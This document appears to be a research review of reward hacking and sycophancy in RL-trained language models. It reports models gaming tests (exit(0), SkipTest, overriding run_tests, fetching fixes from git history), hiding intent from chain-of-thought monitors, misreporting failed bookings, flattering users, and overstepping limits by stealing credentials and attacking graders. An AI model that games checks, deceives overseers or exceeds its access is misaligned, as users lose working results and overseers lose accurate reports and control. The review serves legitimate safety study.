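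If the score doesn't determine which disposition the model learns, how common each one is at the start may. Suppose the initial 5 percent of hard-coding in the worked example is made up of two routes, with the model hard-coding 4 percent of its answers out of habit and 1 percent after reasoning about the grader. Both routes always earn 1, and each has its own logit. Both gain at the expense of real solutions, but the push on each logit is proportional to the route's current probability, so the more common route gains faster. With small steps, by the time the model hard-codes 95 percent of its answers, the ratio of habit to reasoning about the grader has grown from 4:1 to about 56:1. If the starting shares were reversed, reasoning about the grader would be the more common route by the same ratio.

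This makes Turner's withdrawn argument more important than it might seem. In a robot with no concept of reward, no behaviour begins with a thought about reward, so RL has no such behaviour to amplify. After pretraining, some of a language model's behaviour already begins that way, and the share may differ from one model to the next.

The extension ignores generality, which works in the opposite direction. Training on medical advice doesn't reinforce a habit formed on programming tasks, but reasoning about graders can earn reward in both. Whether that makes up for a low starting share depends on how varied the training tasks are and how often the model correctly guesses what the grader will reward. The theory's formulas don't give either quantity for a real model.

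The difference matters most once the model is deployed. A model with a narrow habit causes problems on coding tasks but may be perfectly reliable at everything else. According to the follow-up post on behavioural selection, as models become more capable, one with a patchwork of drives tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, while a coherent reward-seeker has reason to use any new means of getting its score that becomes available.

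## Training experiments in which passing the tests is what gets rewarded

Coding suits experiments on reward hacking because researchers can run hidden tests to check whether code that scored well actually works. Since 2025, several groups have used this check to track cheating from when it first appears in RL. Some studied the training runs that companies use to build their products, and others left a loophole on purpose in a small run of their own.

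### Shortcuts in an OpenAI training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) gives the full account of OpenAI's coding experiment, which rewarded a reasoning model for making all the unit tests pass. The model, a relative of o1 and o3-mini, was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. GPT-4o read the model's transcripts during training and flagged signs of cheating.

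Two tricks spread to nearly every environment, and both kept the tests from running. In one, the model's code called exit(0), a command that ends a program and reports success, and a bug in the environment let this stop the test run early. In the other, the code raised SkipTest, a signal that makes Python's testing software skip a test. In one transcript, the model noted that a whole file reader would be hard to write and that exiting would let the tests end gracefully, though it called this "unnatural". The solution passed every test and earned a high reward.

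RL reinforced each trick soon after it appeared, and the model's use of the trick fell sharply once staff patched the bug that made it work. The paper plots how often each trick was used but gives no peak figure. The fall after each patch is good evidence that the reward had been sustaining the behaviour, since the same model kept training on the same kind of task.

Other cheats were specific to one problem. In one task, the model found a compiled copy of the reference solution that staff had failed to remove, decompiled it and copied the code. In another, it noticed that the tests for a genetic algorithm only checked for a fitness of zero, so it made every fitness zero. When the data library pandas threw an error, the model built a fake local version of it, then deleted or hollowed out 19 other files until the tests passed. OpenAI had blocked the model from editing the test files, but some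 tests relied on other libraries, which the model edited. At least once, the model cheated only after repeatedly failing to write a correct solution. That fits the theory, in which the pressure to cheat is strongest on tasks the model usually fails.

The model's written reasoning revealed much of this cheating. Baker and colleagues could identify the two widespread tricks afterwards with a simple text search, which let them check their monitor, GPT-4o. It caught 95 percent of the cases when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions and final output. Penalising reasoning that showed an intention to cheat made a model cheat less at first, but with enough training it kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention.

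Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The cheating rate rose steadily during training. The true rate may have been higher, since this method would miss solutions that hard-coded the expected answers.

The models often reasoned about how to get past the tests, but the advanced model rarely wrote about itself as a model in training. A separate monitor searched its transcripts for signs that it knew it was in training or under evaluation. The monitor flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole run. Most were false alarms, often triggered when the model referred to itself as ChatGPT. In a few genuine cases, the model guessed that a task looked odd because it was "in training".

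These transcripts are evidence against the idea that each cheat began with an explicit thought about training. They are weaker evidence about beliefs the model didn't write down. A model can also try to satisfy whatever checks its work without thinking about training. Later tests on OpenAI's o3 address that possibility more directly.

### Closing one loophole and leaving another open

OpenAI patched its environments during training, so nobody saw what the same run would have done with the bugs left in. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives a comparison of this kind. The team trained a software-engineering model on real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The version-control program Git stores a project's history, so a careless copy of a project can include later changes, including the fix for the bug the model has to repair. The team removed the obvious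 routes to those changes before training began.

Late in RL, the model found other ways to get the project's history. It reconnected the local copy to GitHub, cloned the project again or downloaded the history with a general-purpose tool such as curl. The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the model that the action was prohibited. They didn't cut off the network because that would also have stopped legitimate work, such as installing packages and reading documentation.

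Without the block, the model learned to fetch the official fixes as it grew more capable. After reading transcripts from the run with the block, the team judged that the cheating had effectively disappeared. The model's average attempt in that run grew from 50 turns to 130. The report gives no cheating rate for either run, and manual checkers find only the cheats they recognise. The block both removed the reward for fetching the fix and told the model not to try, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

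Git history can still expose the fixes that models are asked to write. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) describes models that took fixes from the history and copied target functions from leftover build folders, both in training and when tested on public benchmarks. The researchers deleted the build files, the duplicate source folders and the history that exposed the fixes, and they restored the original tests before scoring.

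A small open project, *Steering RL Training*, separates the causes better. It trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model's code could replace this function by defining another with the same name. The project trained models with and without this loophole and tried several defences, usually running each setup three times.

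| Training | Cheating on evaluation problems afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 0% |
| RL, no loophole | about 0% |
| RL, loophole | about 79% |
| RL, loophole, penalty for every real cheat | about 0% |
| RL, loophole, every real cheat discarded | 0.9% |
| RL, loophole, penalty from a detector that is right 90% of the time | 15% |

Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09 percent of its answers. Each training step scored 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps, which was often enough for the model to learn to cheat through RL. Within 80 to 100 steps, cheats outnumbered correct answers in every run that had the loophole and no defence. By the end, the models cheated on 79 percent of the evaluation problems, and on another 14 percent they gave a correct answer but replaced the test function anyway.

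The runs without a loophole show that RL on programming problems doesn't produce this cheat by itself. But their prompts also left out the test function, so they differ from the other runs in two ways. The penalty runs are a closer comparison because they kept the loophole and the mention of the function and changed only the reward. Cheating stayed near zero in the penalty runs, so the reward caused the cheating in this experiment.

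This doesn't establish why the trained model cheats. The evaluation used ten other function names, such as verify_answer, which rules out little beyond a habit tied to the exact name run_tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned the reward, so the training scores couldn't show which one it had learned. For the same reason, an experiment that varies only the reward can't identify a model's motive.

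In one defence, the training program discarded every real cheat, so no successful cheat earned a reward, but the cheating rate still rose slowly. An answer that solved the problem and also replaced the test function counted as correct and kept its reward. The model therefore learned to replace the function more often, including in some answers that were wrong. Penalising cheats pushed the model away from cheating, which discarding them didn't do.

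Accuracy alone didn't determine how well a detector worked. One of the three runs penalised by a detector that was right 90 percent of the time learned the cheat. None of the runs penalised by a detector that read the model's internal activity did, even though that detector was right only 80 percent of the time during training. *Steering RL Training* suggests that this detector may have picked up precursors of cheating, though the project did not test this.

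### Flawed rewards that models failed to exploit

Models do not always learn to use a loophole. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open-research group EleutherAI describes a test bed that it built to produce cheating, but it had trouble getting models to cheat. The test bed contains about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, and some are hard for the best open models. Each kind has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker measures how much of the score is genuine. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

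EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from the faulty and secure checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstated the cheating, because some genuine but buggy solutions passed a faulty checker by luck.

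Qwen 3 models can learn to exploit loopholes. *Steering RL Training* used a Qwen 3 model, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that in another hackable set-up, Qwen3-4B ended up cheating 79 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 75 percent. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily generalise cheating from one coding problem to another, and it found the same limited transfer when it fine-tuned them on examples of cheating.

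The variety of exploits would explain the difference fairly well. In *Steering RL Training*, every problem had the same loophole and every prompt named the function to replace, so each success reinforced a trick that worked on all the other problems. With 26 exploits, a success on one problem helps with the others only if the model learns something more general than that one trick. This explanation is still a guess, because the projects also used different problems and settings.

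Whether a model learns to cheat also depends partly on chance. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs that used the same recipe without its countermeasure and differed only in their random seed. Seven produced models that cheated, passing between 90 and 100 percent of the visible tests but fully solving fewer than 2 percent of the problems. Two runs collapsed and passed no tests. The remaining model did not cheat, but it passed only 8 percent of the visible tests and fully solved none of the problems. A researcher who ran only that seed might have concluded that the loophole was harmless.

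Different models also respond differently to the same training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three Qwen models with SFT and then RL in a hackable test environment, and afterwards measured cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which specialises in code, cheated 4 percent of the time before SFT and 41 percent after RL. Qwen3-8B cheated 3 percent of the time after SFT and 17 percent after RL. The cheating had therefore spread beyond the environment where the models learned it.

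### Misconduct beyond the tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked how far such a tendency can spread. They trained models with RL in coding environments that Anthropic uses to build its own products. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a reproduction by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the two versions of the design. In one, the model learned about the cheats from its prompt. In the other, it learned about them before RL through synthetic document fine-tuning, training on invented documents that present some claim as true.

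Supplying this knowledge gets round the problem that RL can't reinforce a cheat the model never tries. But it makes the experiment poor evidence of how often models discover cheats unaided, for which OpenAI's run and *Steering RL Training* are better sources. The experiment is more useful for showing that models that took up the cheats also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks, including by sabotaging research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, a name from earlier work in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give malicious answers on other subjects.

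MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies. Penalising cheating worked when the detector was reliable, because a model that doesn't learn to cheat can't generalise from cheating to broader misconduct. Ordinary RL from human feedback, applied after the cheating had taken hold, left a model that behaved well in some contexts and badly in others. When models were told during training that cheating was allowed, they still learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct fell substantially.

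Other groups have found that learning to cheat leads to much less misconduct elsewhere, or none. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two large open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, to cheat through RL alone and found no broader misconduct. It describes UK AISI's results as inconsistent. In UK AISI's experiments, misconduct appeared mostly in tests that gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Overall rates reached only about 4 to 12 percent in the strongest cases and varied a good deal between runs. The paper also says its own environments are almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's. The disagreement could come from the models, the environments or the way the models learned about the cheats, but the results show that a model can learn to cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways.

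Anthropic has since run a larger experiment. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They meant the model to represent what an ordinary training run might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent cheating. Anthropic published the work in August 2026, while investigating incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

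Qi and colleagues tested the model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in simulations of such incidents before and after the training. The starting version never made an unauthorised attack, but the trained version attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In one simulation it stole credentials, moved through a computer cluster and tried to take over the grader. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Unlike the models in the 2025 experiment, it showed no sign of sabotaging research.

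The authors tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the real incidents. The before-and-after comparison supports this conclusion, but it is a looser test than the one in *Steering RL Training* because the starting version lacked all of the additional RL, not just the cheating. A model given the same amount of RL in repaired environments would show how much of the change came from the loopholes.

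### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that a cheat is allowed, so that learning the cheat doesn't teach it broader misconduct. Developers include this permission in the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. The method isn't meant to stop the cheating itself.

The 2025 experiment compared ordinary training with training in which the prompt permitted cheating. Both groups of models learned to cheat in the same environments and for the same reward. A model that skips the tests without permission is going against what its users want, and training may strengthen a general willingness to do that. With permission, an obedient assistant might write the same code. How much else a model learns from a reward therefore depends on both the rewarded behaviour and how the prompt frames it.

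This makes more sense because RL changes the probability of an answer to a particular prompt, and here the prompt includes the permission. How much the change carries over to prompts without the permission depends on how similar the model treats them as being. A prompt that resembles the permission might therefore bring the misconduct back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this weakness in models trained with SFT instead of RL. They trained models on answers that were bad in a narrow way, then asked them unrelated questions to look for broader misconduct. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which served as the inoculation. The inoculation suppressed the misconduct when the model was tested without a system prompt (the standing instruction that developers place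 before a conversation). But harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought some of it back. The same prompts did not cause misconduct in the original model or in models fine-tuned on secure code.

An instruction that means the opposite of the training instruction can still trigger the trained behaviour. Another set of models was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculated models, trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when that instruction returned. They also gave the name at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect was much weaker with a differently worded inoculation, so it depends heavily on the wording.

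Unlike the models in these experiments, Anthropic's learned from answers they wrote themselves, as models do in RL, and wrote out their reasoning during training. Both differences might matter. Dubiński and colleagues tested them by training models to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers, instructions that resembled or reversed the original no longer triggered misconduct. The exact training instruction still did, in about 12 percent of answers to unrelated questions, compared with about 22 percent when the false answers came from another model. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

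Inoculation prompting in RL may therefore leave less hidden misconduct than these fine-tuning results suggest, but there is no good reason to expect it to remove all of it. Ordinary safety tests could miss what remains because they seldom resemble the training prompts, whereas a coding assistant in real use will often receive prompts that do.

Later work examined what brings the misconduct back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produce in a model. The suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when this activity was closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt, and similarity in activity predicted the return better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the permitted context with an invented word that the model had learned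 at an earlier stage of training. Every tested cue containing the word raised the rate of misconduct, and a sentence denying that the model was in that context often did too.

Permission to cheat may also need to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then used RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent broader misconduct, so they evidently protected this model less than direct permission had protected Anthropic's.

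Inoculation also gives only limited protection against the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training* measured whether models still replaced the test function once the permission was gone. Inoculation helped modestly, but its effect varied widely between runs and it somewhat reduced coding performance.

### Confining the cheat to removable weights

GRAFT, a method published on Anthropic's alignment blog in October 2026, also lets the model learn the cheat, but is meant to store it where developers can delete it (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). Before RL, developers attach an adapter, a separate set of weights, to the model. When a monitor flags an answer as a cheat, the training program confines the resulting changes to the adapter, which developers remove after training.

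The method addresses a weakness of penalising detected cheats, which can teach the model to prefer the ones the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues found that removing the adapter could prevent both detected and undetected cheats, while the model still learned the intended task. Presumably the undetected cheats had come to depend on the same weights as the detected ones. The experiments so far cover only small models and simple monitors. A large model might learn cheats that have little in common with those its monitor flags, and nothing would then keep the undetected ones in the adapter.

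## When human approval is the reward: sycophancy and stray habits

Hidden tests can show whether rewarded code works. No such test exists for advice, conversation or comments on a poem, so developers train chat assistants largely on human approval. A model can win approval by agreeing with people who are wrong, and many researchers see this as the source of sycophancy. The mechanism is simple enough to calculate, but evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the sycophancy in chat models is present before preference training.

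### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The reward model gives each answer a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the choices people make between pairs of answers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. The further A's reward rises above B's, the closer the predicted probability that A is chosen gets to 100 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

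Suppose raters compare an agreeable answer with a frank one and choose the agreeable one 55 percent of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly has a gap of

r_agreeable − r_frank = log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

In the RL that follows, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The training program tries to maximise

average reward − b · KL(π, π₀).

In this expression, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are, and b sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

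π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / b)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r / b), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling affects both answers equally, so the odds of the agreeable answer against the frank one grow by a factor of exp(0.20 / b). With b = 0.05, that factor is about 55. A model that initially gave each answer half the time ends up giving the agreeable one about 98 percent of the time.

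| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable answers, starting from 50% | Agreeable answers, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 74% |

With b = 1, a model that starts from an even split ends up matching the raters' 55:45 preference. With a weaker penalty it exaggerates that preference, because always giving the higher-reward answer earns the most reward, however small the difference. This exaggeration requires no wish to please, and it also happens to preferences that developers welcome. If raters had favoured the frank answer by 55 to 45, training with b = 0.05 would have made the model frank 98 percent of the time.

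These figures describe the best possible solution, which a real training run only approximates. They also apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the method from the same preference formula and the same solution.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends the calculation to real models, which choose among countless possible answers. It divides the possible answers to a prompt containing a false belief into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Training makes endorsement more common exactly when the average of exp(r / b) is higher among the endorsing answers. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, training has little endorsement to amplify.

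Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing this result. Suppose there are ten equally common corrections, and raters prefer an endorsing answer to nine of them by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth, an unusually good one, to the endorsement by 99 to 1. Raters choose the endorsement in 54 percent of all comparisons. But the tenth correction's reward is so high that the average reward for corrections exceeds the reward for the endorsement, and training makes the model correct people more often.

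### What people prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, then looked for its cause in preference data. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

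"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

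Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections had no explanation. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

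Agreement isn't always a fault, because sometimes the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

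In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. The worked example's 55 percent is therefore plausible, although these averages don't separate agreeableness from other qualities people may have liked.

Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, it exceeded 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed much more when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for flattery depends on who is judging and what the developer asks them to judge. Even rewarding agreement with valid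 claims is risky, because a model may learn to agree more generally.

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers per prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less likely on the others, as the theory predicts.

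Models can also flatter users in ways that factual questions don't reveal. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with people answering requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases and people in 22 percent. When given posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided on average with 42 percent of the posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy too, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences between preferred and rejected answers as small.

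### Winning approval without being right

People can also reward a wrong answer because they believe it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between the correctness the developer wants, the approval of a person with limited time, and the score used in training to predict that approval. Optimising the score can increase approval without making answers more correct.

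They tested this with two models of about 7 billion weights. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which were which. The 35 people judging answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All of them earned more for judging correctly.

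| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers people accepted, before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented evidence that people found more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true measure of correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. RL alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the flaws in the reward seem to have mattered.

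The programming reward came from tests rather than people. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, incorrect programs could still pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests. But training on easy tests could produce the same code without the model predicting anything about people, because evaluators also tend to write easy tests.

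Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme case, in which the reward came directly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. The simulated users tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error, and it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. Some rated the assistant highly when it encouraged these plans, and it learned to do so.

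The assistant learned this even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it, and it still gave the other users appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. RL can produce such selective behaviour without any calculation by the model. The prompts described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and RL can raise the probability of an answer to one kind of prompt while leaving it low for another. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their results show what such feedback can teach a model but don't indicate how many real users would give it. Other researchers have tested whether training on sycophancy can also lead a model to tamper with its reward.

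### How much comes from preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of RL, and inferred that earlier training stages had probably contributed. Until recently, few researchers could track sycophancy across training stages, because companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this with three open model families whose developers had published a version from each stage. Their three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, and how much social sycophancy it showed. The social sycophancy test used a method based on Cheng and colleagues' work. Each cell below gives the scores after pretraining, SFT and preference training, in that order,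 and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3, 3 billion weights | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Tülu 3, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a correct answer | 66 → 53 → 48% | 78 → 61 → 64% | 59 → 51 → 45% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71 → 92 → 92% | 72 → 80 → 82% | 72 → 85 → 92% |
| Social sycophancy | 41 → 77 → 74% | 53 → 84 → 88% | 48 → 75 → 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the SFT version scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained version. Later RL could matter more than the preference stage. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, to 93.5 percent, in a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. Someone comparing only the SFT model with the finished one might have attributed that rise to preference training.

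This is strong evidence that human preferences aren't the main direct cause of sycophancy in these three families, though they may still contribute. The developers used DPO or a related method for preference training, so the results might differ for RL against a reward model. Many of the SFT examples also came from larger commercial models that had been trained on preferences, and the examples could have picked up sycophancy from those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence. They also used the models' internal activity to estimate how sycophantic the training data was. On average, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data slightly favoured sycophancy. But SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

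Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly, with a language model as the grader. They chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions emphasising it and another emphasising its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with RL under each set. The instructions emphasising social harmony rewarded the model for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts, although the request that produced them had not mentioned sycophancy.

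After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of answers, and those trained on the opposites did so in 36.9 percent. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training, from about 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. This shows that the grader's instructions can cause sycophancy, but the effect was far smaller than in the worked example. When the researchers chose values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

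The prompt can have a larger effect than that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question and compared the answers of 14 finished models with and without it. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The weights did not change, so the difference came entirely from the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

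The best-known failure began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

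In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

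A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If the primary reward counts for 80 percent of the total and user feedback for 20 percent, the agreeable answer scores 0.14 lower overall. With b = 0.05 and an even start, training leaves the model choosing it about 6 percent of the time. If the weights change to 60 and 40 percent, the agreeable answer scores 0.02 higher and the model chooses it about 60 percent of the time, even though the primary reward, which discourages flattery, still has most of the weight.

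Users' ratings may also be especially likely to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people reward answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

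The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it mostly measured user approval, which training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because they were comparing the model's behaviour with how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

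### The goblins

A reward can also teach a model a habit that nobody intended, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The models were using these creatures in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming at first but became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

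OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration alone doesn't show that the reward caused the habit, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and could have encouraged mentions of goblins without it.

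The better evidence came from the training records, where OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words, which its designers had not intended. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the scores came from people, a reward model or another language model following a set of instructions.

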